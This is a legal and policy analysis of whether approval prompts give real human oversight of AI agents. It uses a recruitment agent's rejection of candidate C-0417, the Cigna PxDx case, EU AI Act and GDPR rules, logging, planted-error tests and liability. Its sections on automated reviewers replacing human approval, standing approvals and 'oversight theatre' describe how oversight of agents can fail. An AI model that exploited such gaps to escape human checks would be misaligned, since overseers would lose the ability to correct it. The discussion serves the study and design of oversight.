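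One of the four parts of Singapore's framework is about keeping humans accountable. Companies should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Rejecting a candidate is a good place for a checkpoint, so the firm can say its prompt follows this advice. A standing approval for `set_candidate_status` would remove the checkpoint after the first few candidates.

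The framework also lists automation bias as a risk with systems that have performed reliably in the past, Fintech News Singapore reports. A recruiter who has seen 100 sensible rejections before C-0417's faces that risk. The firm would therefore have put the checkpoint where the framework advises but ignored its warning about automation bias.

Another part advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start. The firm could let the agent propose a candidate's status but withhold the tool for changing it. The recruiter would then have to enter each rejection in the database, which takes longer than clicking to approve it but still doesn't guarantee that they read the CV.

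### Where the four texts agree and differ

| | Status | When the human acts | Must they look beyond the AI's output? | Does one uninformed click pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force; existing users have until 1 January 2027 | Before the decision | Yes, at other relevant information | No |
| Colorado | Applies from 1 January 2027; enforcement may come later | After an adverse decision, on request | Yes, at available primary evidence | No |
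| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | While people supervise the system | No specific test in the summaries | Not as supervision, though the hook may help |
| Singapore | Guidance since January 2026 | At significant checkpoints | No binding test | There is no legal test to pass |

California and Colorado both require a reviewer who understands the output, can change the decision and considers something other than the output. Only Colorado adds that the reviewer must not default to the system. This rule addresses automation bias more directly than anything else in these texts, but it will be hard to apply, because a manager who often agrees with the agent hasn't necessarily deferred to it.

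California uses human review to determine whether its rules apply, while Colorado lets candidates demand a review once its rules apply. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Colorado gives people no right to opt out, and that a Californian business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. A firm that wanted one process for both states could offer every rejected candidate a proper human review with the CV open. That should satisfy Colorado and secure the Californian exception, even if the original approval click involved no real review.

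### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

No reported ruling has yet applied any of the four texts to an approval prompt. The closest American dispute is over the accusation that the health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on denials in bulk.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis codes and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policies. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents for these figures.

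At that rate, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time. But an average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. If a doctor approves a batch of 1,000 denials after 20 minutes, the average is 1.2 seconds whether the doctor read a few files closely or looked at none.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that its doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files. According to the complaint, Cigna's insurance policies promised that decisions on medical necessity would be made "by a Medical Director". The patients also cited section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary.

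Cigna disputes most of this. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx sped up approvals and sent doubtful claims to medical directors, who reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing off on a denial. Patients could appeal, and medical directors could reverse a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary.

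Cigna also pointed out that the patients themselves alleged that doctors used the tool to deny claims. It argued that a doctor had therefore made every decision, as the policy required.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on 30 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed, without deciding, that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard, under which a court overturns a plan administrator's reading only if the administrator abused its discretion. Even under that standard, he found that reading the policy to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the policy's plain language.

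He reached the same result on the statute. If the allegations were true, the algorithm, rather than a licensed professional, denied the requests. Doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't "even provide oversight for the algorithm".

The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he had to accept the patients' factual allegations. He didn't find that doctors took 1.2 seconds, or that Cigna broke the law. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified policy terms entitling them to the treatments. Three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their claims and they offered nothing to contradict it.

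Two claims survived for some of the others, one for breach of fiduciary duty under the federal law on employee benefit plans and one under California's unfair competition law. The judge noted that, separately from payment, the patients could seek an order making Cigna change how it handles insurance claims.

The case is still far from a final decision. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, lists only two remaining plaintiffs and reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In it, the parties asked the court to set deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' class-action arguments and March 2027 for the last reply. The existing schedule set a trial for 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs in a parallel Connecticut case seek to represent people nationwide whose claims went through PxDx. A Cigna spokesperson called that case a "baseless" copycat suit, Healthcare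 Dive reported.

### What the ruling means for batch approval

A firm whose recruiter approved 300 rejections in an hour would want to argue, as Cigna did, that a person made the decisions because a person clicked to approve them. Judge Drozd's ruling shows that a court may reject this argument before trial if a text reserves the decision for a particular kind of person and the claimant plausibly alleges that software made it.

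Spending longer on each review wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The recruiter's average of 12 seconds is ten times the 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna, but the judge set no minimum time. He relied on the 1.2-second figure only when discussing the statute. His reading of the policy depended on who made the decision, so a doctor who waited a minute before pushing the button might still not have satisfied it.

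The patients' separate legal claims also matter for C-0417. They couldn't yet show that Cigna owed them money, but some could still challenge how it had reviewed their insurance claims. Similarly, a job candidate might have a complaint about a review that was only a formality, even if a careful recruiter would have rejected them too, provided some law or promise entitled them to a real review.

The comparison has limits, because PxDx isn't an agent. By Cigna's description, it checks codes against criteria the company has already set, and doesn't plan steps or choose tools. The judge also didn't consider an approval prompt that interrupts a single tool call. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a trial could show that Cigna's doctors reviewed much more than the patients allege.

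Some of the differences make the recruiter's position worse. A doctor can perhaps check quickly whether a diagnosis code appears on a list, because the list settles most of the question. The recruiter has no such list for judging whether someone's career suits a job.

The biggest difference from Cigna's case helps the firm. A statute and policy wording reserved Cigna's decision for medical professionals, but none of the four texts reserves hiring decisions for a human in the same way. However, if the firm's careers page promises that "an experienced recruiter decides every application", C-0417's lawyer could cite that promise much as the patients cited "by a Medical Director".

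## What an approval prompt would need in order to count, and how to prove it

The prompt about C-0417 showed a candidate number, a vacancy number and the word "rejected". A software company could build a much better one, and some of the improvements would be easy. Others depend less on the prompt itself than on who answers it and what the firm does with the answers.

### Rebuilding the recruitment prompt

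Six changes would meet most of the objections to the original prompt:

| Change | Legal element it serves | What a protocol could require | What only the host or deployer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about consequential calls | Measures commensurate with the risks, Article 14(3) | A label on calls that nobody can undo | Decide which calls matter to candidates |
| Show the reason and the evidence | Interpreting the output, Article 14(4)(c); considering the relevant data, GDPR | Fields for a reason and a source document | Display them legibly |
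| Send the prompt to an assigned overseer | Competence, training, authority and support, Article 26(2) | A field for the approver's identity | Choose and train that person |
| Allow a delay and a reversal | Overriding or reversing the output, Article 14(4)(d) | An "undo" call with a deadline | Hold back the rejection emails |
| Restrict standing approvals | Deciding "in any particular situation", Article 14(4)(d) | A scope and expiry date for each approval | Switch off "Always allow" for rejections |
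| Plant known errors | Awareness of automation bias, Article 14(4)(b); effectiveness, Article 14(1) | Very little | Run the test and act on the result |

These are things a protocol could demand. At present, the Model Context Protocol mostly just recommends that hosts ask a person.

Suppose the agent makes four calls per applicant: it opens the CV, opens the job description, saves a note and changes the status. For 240 applicants, asking for approval of every call would produce 960 prompts, and asking only about the 200 rejections would cut that by almost four-fifths. In a host that grants permission tool by tool, the developer would have to split `set_candidate_status` into several tools so that rejecting someone always requires a person's approval but moving them to "under review" doesn't.

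Little evidence suggests that fewer prompts make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people approved no fewer unwanted actions with 10 prompts than with 18. 200 rejections are still too many for one afternoon, so the firm would need to spread them over several days or people.

With the reason and the evidence added, the prompt might look like this:

```text
Reject candidate C-0417 for vacancy V-88?

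Requirement:      at least 2 years' experience
Agent's reading:  14 months (March 2021 to May 2022)
From the CV:      "Site engineer, March 2021 - May 2024"

If you reject:    email goes out tomorrow at 10:00
                  you can undo the rejection until then
Assigned to:      senior recruiter for V-88

[Open CV] [Reject] [Keep under review] [Invite] [Stop the agent]
```

The agent read 2024 as 2022, and the recruiter can now see that in seconds. The host has to copy the quotation directly from the file, because a model that misread the date would probably retype it wrongly too. Research gives this design some support, since explanations tend to reduce over-reliance when they make the output easy to check. But the extract only covers what the agent selected. If the agent overlooked a second job on page two of the CV, the prompt would still look convincing, and the recruiter would have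 to open the file to discover the omission.

Sending the prompt to an assigned overseer is mostly the firm's job, because a protocol can carry a person's identity but can't make that person competent. Choosing someone experienced would probably help, as it did in the mammogram experiment, but it wouldn't be enough.

The host could delay approval by disabling the buttons for ten seconds. This might make the recruiter think or might only make them wait, and none of the experiments on approval prompts described earlier tested it. Holding the emails overnight has a clearer benefit, because the firm can correct a rejection before the candidate hears of it, and somebody may notice in the meantime that 40 rejections give the same odd reason.

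Restricting standing approvals would go against what many users want. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. However, when its automated reviewer is on, Claude Code sets aside any standing approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. A recruitment host could do the same with standing approvals that cover rejections.

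The last change measures whether the others have worked. The Spanish agency AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 (2025) lists "forced error" among its measures for making overseers aware of automation bias. The firm could plant mistaken rejections of fictitious candidates, as in the X-ray screening example, and count how many the recruiter catches.

The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If the recruiter catches 16 of 20, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the recruiter catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. At two planted errors a day, reaching 100 takes ten working weeks. The firm also has to count the sound rejections that the recruiter denied, because otherwise someone who denied everything would get a perfect score. The test covers only the kinds of mistake the firm thought to plant.

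### What the log can prove

An ordinary approval record shows which account was used to click a button, and when. It doesn't show what was on the screen or whether the person understood it. Priem, commenting on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, argues that what a reviewer saw and whether they could still intervene exist as facts only at the moment of decision. If they aren't recorded then, later documentation can't reconstruct them.

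The AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be technically able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the identity of the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a screening agent's log to name the recruiter or preserve the prompt.

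Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If C-0417 complains in the eighth month, the record may already have been deleted. A firm that expects to rely on the recruiter's click should keep the record longer, as far as data protection law allows.

To be useful in a dispute, the record would need to contain:

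- the prompt exactly as it appeared, with the versions of the host and the model
- who was logged in, and whether the firm had assigned them as overseer
- which documents they opened before answering
- the answer, the time, and whether it came from a person, a standing approval or an automated reviewer
- whether the change took effect, and whether anyone later reversed it

Even this record proves only that the recruiter had the means to think about the case and did some of the things a careful person would do, not that they thought about it. It records the recruiter's behaviour in great detail, so the firm has to justify it under data protection law. If the firm uses AI to score recruiters' attention from these logs, that AI may itself be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that monitor workers' performance.

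Response times and override rates are the obvious statistics to take from such a log. An override rate by itself says little, because it mixes three quantities. If the agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the recruiter catches a share *d* of those errors, and the recruiter wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct proposals, then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two recruiters can have the same override rate but miss very different numbers of errors. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, and a recruiter catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct proposals, the override rate is about 2.6%. The rate is also about 2.6% if an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a recruiter catches only 17% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct proposals. In 1,000 cases, the first recruiter misses four errors and the second misses 83.

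The firm can estimate *d* by planting errors and *e* by having a second person recheck a random sample of the agent's proposals. With both estimates, it can begin to interpret the override rate. Response times also need careful interpretation. Twelve seconds may be enough to review the rebuilt prompt about C-0417, which shows the contradiction on the screen, but far too short to review a rejection based on "weak leadership experience".

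### Making the action depend on the approval

A log records what happened, but it can't stop a host from carrying out an action other than the one the recruiter approved. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that the task force doesn't necessarily endorse. Das describes himself as an independent inventor.

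His example is a job application. The agent proposes to reject applicant 81274, and the system computes a digest, a short code derived from the proposal that changes if any detail does. A reviewer approves that exact proposal, and the approval carries the same code. Just before the HR database changes the record, a separate checkpoint verifies that the codes match, that the reviewer had authority, and that nobody has used or revoked the approval. If any check fails, the record stays unchanged. An approval to reject applicant 81274 therefore can't be used to reject applicant 91311, or reused to reject 100 applicants.

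This would improve on the Model Context Protocol's ordinary tool call, where the server can't check whether anyone approved. It would also prevent a host from showing an approval prompt and then proceeding regardless of what the recruiter clicks. But the checkpoint has to control every route to the database, and Das accepts that making the check and the action a single step is harder when they happen on different systems.

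Das states explicitly that the draft doesn't determine whether oversight under Article 14 is legally sufficient, and leaves that to the responsible legal or organisational authority. The draft treats human approval as a condition that only some deployments will set. It is right not to go further, because a recruiter who clicks "Reject" 300 times an hour without reading would still produce 300 cryptographically valid approvals.

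### Testing oversight before the agent goes live

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether somebody told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

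A checklist is easy to use, but the original prompt about C-0417 could score quite well on one. The firm could show that the recruiter had training, had read a warning and could click "Deny". An experiment would instead measure how often recruiters caught a misread date.

Current practice leans towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks and labels each one as a control (a check of processes and safeguards) or an empirical test. All seven of its checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. Five of its seven checks for technical robustness are tests, including deliberate fault injection. A planted error is fault injection for the human part of the system, so there is no obvious reason for an auditor to test only the technical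 part.

For the screening agent, the provider could test the old and new prompt designs on 15 recruiters each. Each recruiter would answer 200 prompts, ten of them with planted errors, at about 45 seconds per prompt. That comes to 75 hours of recruiters' time in total and 150 planted errors per design. The result would be less precise than 150 independent trials, because one inattentive recruiter would affect ten of them. A provider with hundreds of customers could easily afford this, but a small recruitment firm probably couldn't.

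Langer and colleagues raise harder problems than cost. Results from one workplace may not carry over to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed right answer. People can agree that a year is wrong, but definitions of fairness conflict, so researchers can't simply plant an "unfair rejection" and count who catches it.

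They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify it afterwards as the best possible option. This is a good reason to set the pass mark before the test. For example, a provider could commit to withdrawing the prompt if recruiters caught fewer than 70% of planted date errors.

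### The draft European standard

A pass mark could also come from a technical standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. For a long time, the relevant one for human oversight was prEN 18229-1, and AESIA's December 2025 guide still describes that draft as covering logging, transparency and human oversight.

The drafters have since split it into three parts. Part 1, prEN 18229-1, now covers only logging, as the May 2026 draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists Part 2 as transparency. Human oversight, including the rules on approval prompts, has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3.

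None of the three is final. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) entry shows that Part 1 went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and is not harmonised. An international standard on AI logging was further along but still unfinished in June, according to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, published Part 3 as a draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) catalogue entry.

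The text of Part 3 is on sale from €105.20, but DIN publishes the table of contents free of charge. Several headings bear on approval prompts:

- "Testing for automation bias" is separate from "Awareness of automation bias", which suggests that a warning in the manual won't be enough.
- "Overload and conflict" and "Reaction timeframe" come under risk management, so the drafters have at least considered a reviewer with too many prompts or too little time.
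- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" has its own clause, which matters for agents that act faster than people can follow.
- "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse" are three separate functions. The headings don't show whether a provider needs all three.

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approving each action beforehand. A prompt that appears only for risky calls might count as alert-triggered intervention, but one that appears for every call fits none of the three categories well.

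If the standard becomes final, it could give providers a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the reference to a harmonised standard is published in the Official Journal of the EU, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show why the system falls short. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can instead argue directly from Article 14, but without the presumption.

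The presumption would protect the provider more than the recruitment firm. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 3 is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption concerns the system's design, so it wouldn't show that the firm chose a competent overseer under Article 26, or that a human made the decision about C-0417 under the GDPR.

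The mechanism has started to operate for another part of the Act. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026 (reported in Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). That standard covers quality management, so a provider can't use it to defend its approval prompt.

Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote, aiming for late 2026. They also cite a think tank's conclusion that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The Commission also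 plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements (European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026)). Neither these guidelines nor the standard will replace the Court's reading of "effectively".

### Setting limits in advance

A better prompt still interrupts the agent 200 times. Baum and colleagues propose to move much of the human's work to before the agent starts, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda", which for the screening agent might contain:

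- purposes: produce a shortlist for vacancy V-88 by Friday
- authorisation boundaries: read CVs and propose statuses, but don't email anyone or use applicants' ages
- considerations: don't count a career break against anyone, and prefer an interview when a CV is ambiguous
- escalation triggers: stop and ask if a rejection depends on calculating dates, or if the rejection rate for any group rises well above the others

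The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards the person inspects what it did across all the applications, revises the agenda and starts the next round. Approval prompts remain as escalation triggers, so the person sees fewer of them and has decided beforehand what each one is for.

If the agent rejects nearly everyone with a career break, no single prompt reveals the harm. The trigger on group rejection rates can stop the agent halfway, and the inspection shows the person which consideration to rewrite.

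Baum and colleagues argue that the approach is compatible with Article 14. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons, which helps an overseer interpret the output. They must also be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, which supports monitoring, and to change the agenda and have the agent follow the change, which supports overriding and stopping the agent. These requirements cover items (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), but not item (b), on automation bias. A person who skims a long inspection report may rely on the agent just as much as one who clicks through prompts.

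They acknowledge other weaknesses. A firm can turn agendas and inspection records into "oversight theatre" that satisfies an auditor but changes nothing. Employers have to provide time for the work. The framework assumes one responsible person and doesn't yet extend to shared oversight or oversight by an institution, so it doesn't cover a recruitment firm with five recruiters. They also leave open whether writing an agenda could amount to a substantial modification and make the firm the provider.

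The closest experimental evidence is discouraging, because people in Yan's study who set rules in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than those who answered every prompt. But their rules were much cruder than an agenda, and the participants could not inspect the results and try again.

A person sees the rejection of C-0417 before it goes through only if somebody thought of the trigger about dates. Otherwise, the firm might have effective oversight under Article 14 and still have made a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

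### When another AI model answers the prompt

Claude Code has gone further and removed most prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started with the automated reviewer on. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic presents this as a safety feature and doesn't claim that it satisfies Article 14.

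Suppose the screening agent's provider did the same, and recruiters saw only the rejections that a second model had blocked. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the system. Nobody has ruled on whether supervising only the second model meets that requirement.

The provider has a reasonable case that they can:

1. Article 14(1) requires people to oversee the system. It doesn't require them to look at each output, and the Act demands individual confirmation only for biometric matches.
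2. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, and an automated reviewer can be such a measure.
3. The agent and the reviewer together form the system, so a person who can monitor the results, change the reviewer's rules and stop everything is overseeing it.
4. Oversight has to be effective, and in Anthropic's test with planted commands the reviewer caught far more than people did.

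AESIA's guide supports the first step. It says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, but that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding verification and governance must be.

The first objection is that if the reviewer silently allows C-0417's rejection, the recruiter doesn't know there is anything to override. Standing approvals have the same problem. The recruiter may also come to trust the reviewer as uncritically as they trusted the agent, which would shift the automation bias from the agent to the reviewer. The two models can also make the same mistake, since a reviewer given the same badly scanned CV may also read 2022.

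Anthropic's results don't apply to hiring either. Its reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Changing one applicant's status in the firm's own database appears to be none of these, so such a reviewer could work perfectly and still allow every unfair rejection. The provider would need a reviewer that checked rejections against CVs, and would have to test it on that task. Returning to manual prompts after repeated blocks also has a drawback, because the recruiter receives the hardest cases after a long stretch with nothing to do.

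The better reading is that an automated reviewer can be an oversight measure but not the overseer, because the words "natural persons" exclude it however accurate it is. Whether people oversee the whole arrangement depends on what they can see and do. A recruiter who gets a daily list of allowed rejections, can open any file before the emails go out, and regularly rechecks a sample has a good claim to be overseeing it, unlike one who gets only a monthly count of blocked calls. The answer is simpler under the GDPR, because a second model adds no human involvement.

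### Green's objection to human oversight rules

All these improvements assume that people could check the agent if the arrangement were good enough. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies. The evidence suggested that people couldn't provide the oversight the policies called for. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimised faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency could adopt one and point to the human who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Vendors and agencies could then avoid responsibility for the harm.

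The argument fits C-0417's prompt well. The firm might have hesitated to let software reject people without the prompt, but now it can tell candidates and regulators that a recruiter approves every decision, even if the recruiter catches almost no mistakes.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then have to be able to review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead.

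One reply is that oversight can be measured and improved, so past failures don't prove that it must fail. Langer and colleagues take roughly this view, although the experiments they call for would produce evidence close to what Green demands. The two positions differ mainly in what follows from a bad result. A designer will want to try another prompt, while under Green's approach the agency can't justify using the algorithm until it finds something that works.

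Johann Laux, who co-wrote the work on automation bias in the AI Act, replied differently in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are fallible and sometimes have bad incentives, and borrows from democratic theory the idea of designing institutions on the assumption that people in power will make mistakes and need others to check them. On this view, the recruiter can stay, but a second reviewer and an outside check should be added because the recruiter is unreliable. Baum and colleagues concede more to Green. They acknowledge that human involvement can legitimise decisions that nobody really controls, and claim only that their framework makes this illusion of control easier to identify.

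Green's proposal also fits private companies badly, because a recruitment firm has no electorate to approve its software, whereas a city council can put a hiring algorithm to a public vote. The first half of the proposal is easier to apply. Before relying on the prompt, the firm would have to explain why an agent should propose rejections at all and show what share of planted errors its recruiters catch. If they caught 14%, the firm would have to stop using the agent for rejections until it had a check that worked.

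## Who bears the loss when a person approves a harmful action

Suppose the firm kept its original prompt, the recruiter clicked "Allow once", and C-0417 lost a chance at a job because of a misread date. A regulator may want to fine somebody, and C-0417 may want compensation. The recruitment firm, the software company and the recruiter may then argue about which of them should ultimately pay.

The approval click can affect each of these questions differently. A provider can owe a fine even if its design hasn't hurt anybody yet, and a candidate can suffer a loss that nobody has to compensate. The firm and its vendor can shift the cost of a claim between them by contract, but this can't reduce what C-0417 is owed.

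### Fines under the AI Act

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaching its duties, including those under Article 14, and a deployer for breaching Article 26, for instance by assigning approval prompts to untrained staff. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger companies.

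A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a recruitment firm with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. Neither can be fined before the duties begin in December 2027.

The fines apply to providers, deployers and other operators, not to an employee, such as the recruiter, who answers approval prompts for a firm.

When an authority sets a fine, it has to consider how many people the breach affected, whether the firm was negligent, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. An approval prompt could count in the firm's favour as one of those measures, but it could also count against the firm if the firm's own log recorded a recruiter approving 300 rejections an hour and nobody intervened.

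Companies that give authorities misleading information can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A firm should therefore check that its log supports a statement such as "a recruiter reviewed every rejection" before making it to an authority.

None of this money goes to C-0417.

### Compensation for the candidate

C-0417's most promising claim is probably against the recruitment firm under the GDPR. If a court finds that the recruiter's click was only a token gesture, and no exception applies, the firm has breached Article 22. Article 82 then gives C-0417 a right to compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

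The firm can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible, and blaming the recruiter isn't enough to prove that. In April 2024, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court held that a controller can't avoid liability simply by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority.

The loss is harder to quantify, because a careful recruiter might also have rejected C-0417. French courts can compensate a lost chance in proportion to its likelihood. If the job was worth €18,000 more than C-0417's current one over the relevant period, and the chance of getting it was one in four, the award might be €4,500. German courts are generally much more reluctant to award anything for a lost chance.

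EU equality law offers another route to compensation if the agent counted a career break against C-0417 and this put women at a disadvantage. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Draehmpaehl* (1997) that a member state can't make compensation for sex discrimination in hiring depend on the employer's fault, so the recruiter's good faith is no defence. But the Court let states cap the award at three months' salary for applicants who wouldn't have got the job anyway. Such claims are normally against the employer, so the firm's client might be liable for the actions of an agent it didn't know about.

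### Defective software under the Product Liability Directive

C-0417 might also consider suing the company that built the agent. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

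Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December (corrected from 9 December in the original text), according to the law firm Reed Smith's progress survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament adopted its bill in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

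The 1985 directive still governs older products. But a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so an agent first sold in 2025 can later come under the new rules.

The directive works best for physical harm. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to cut the heating bill. The agent shows the prompt "Apply winter schedule?", the owner clicks "Allow", and the schedule turns the heating off during a frost. A pipe bursts and ruins €10,000 of flooring.

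The agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product and how people will foreseeably use it. Recital 31, in the preamble, weakens the position of manufacturers who rely on approval prompts. Under that recital, foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of a machine operator whose concentration has lapsed, and an owner who clicks without reading is in much the same position. Warnings also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so "Always check the agent's actions" wouldn't be enough.

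The manufacturer has some protection too. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the homeowner can't win merely by showing that a rival's prompt would have mentioned the frost.

The homeowner normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must presume the defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the directive requires it
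- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use

A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 14 could affect compensation through the presumption about safety requirements. If a high-risk medical AI agent injures a patient, and the patient proves that clinicians couldn't effectively oversee it, the court would probably have to presume that the agent was defective. The preamble applies the same presumption to products that lack legally required logging functions.

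The effect of an approval on the award depends on who gave it. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. A court that put the homeowner's share of a €10,000 loss at 20% would award €8,000. But if a neighbour looking after the house approved the schedule, the neighbour would normally count as a third party, whose act doesn't reduce the award. A nurse's approval doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured patient either, even though the nurse is a trained professional. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of that amount from the hospital under national law.

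### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so C-0417 will get nothing for the rejection alone. If the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury, C-0417 could in principle claim for that, but would need to show that the agent's lack of safety caused the injury.

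The directive also excludes business losses. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property that they use only for work and data that someone uses for work even part of the time. If an agent wipes a freelancer's laptop, the directive doesn't cover the client files. It may cover the family photos, unless the freelancer can restore them from a backup at no cost.

The directive also affects who pays when a tool server is defective. If the host's manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, the manufacturer is liable for the harm that results, even if a volunteer wrote the component and gave it away. But supporting the Model Context Protocol doesn't amount to consenting to every server a user might connect, so the manufacturer isn't automatically liable for those servers. It still has to allow for their foreseeable effects when it designs the host.

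### Negligence and employers' liability

People whose losses these rules don't cover have to rely on national law, usually by proving that somebody was negligent. C-0417 would have to show that the software company owed job applicants a duty of care, that a two-line prompt breached it, and that a better prompt would probably have saved the application. Many legal systems are cautious about recognising such a duty when the loss is purely financial.

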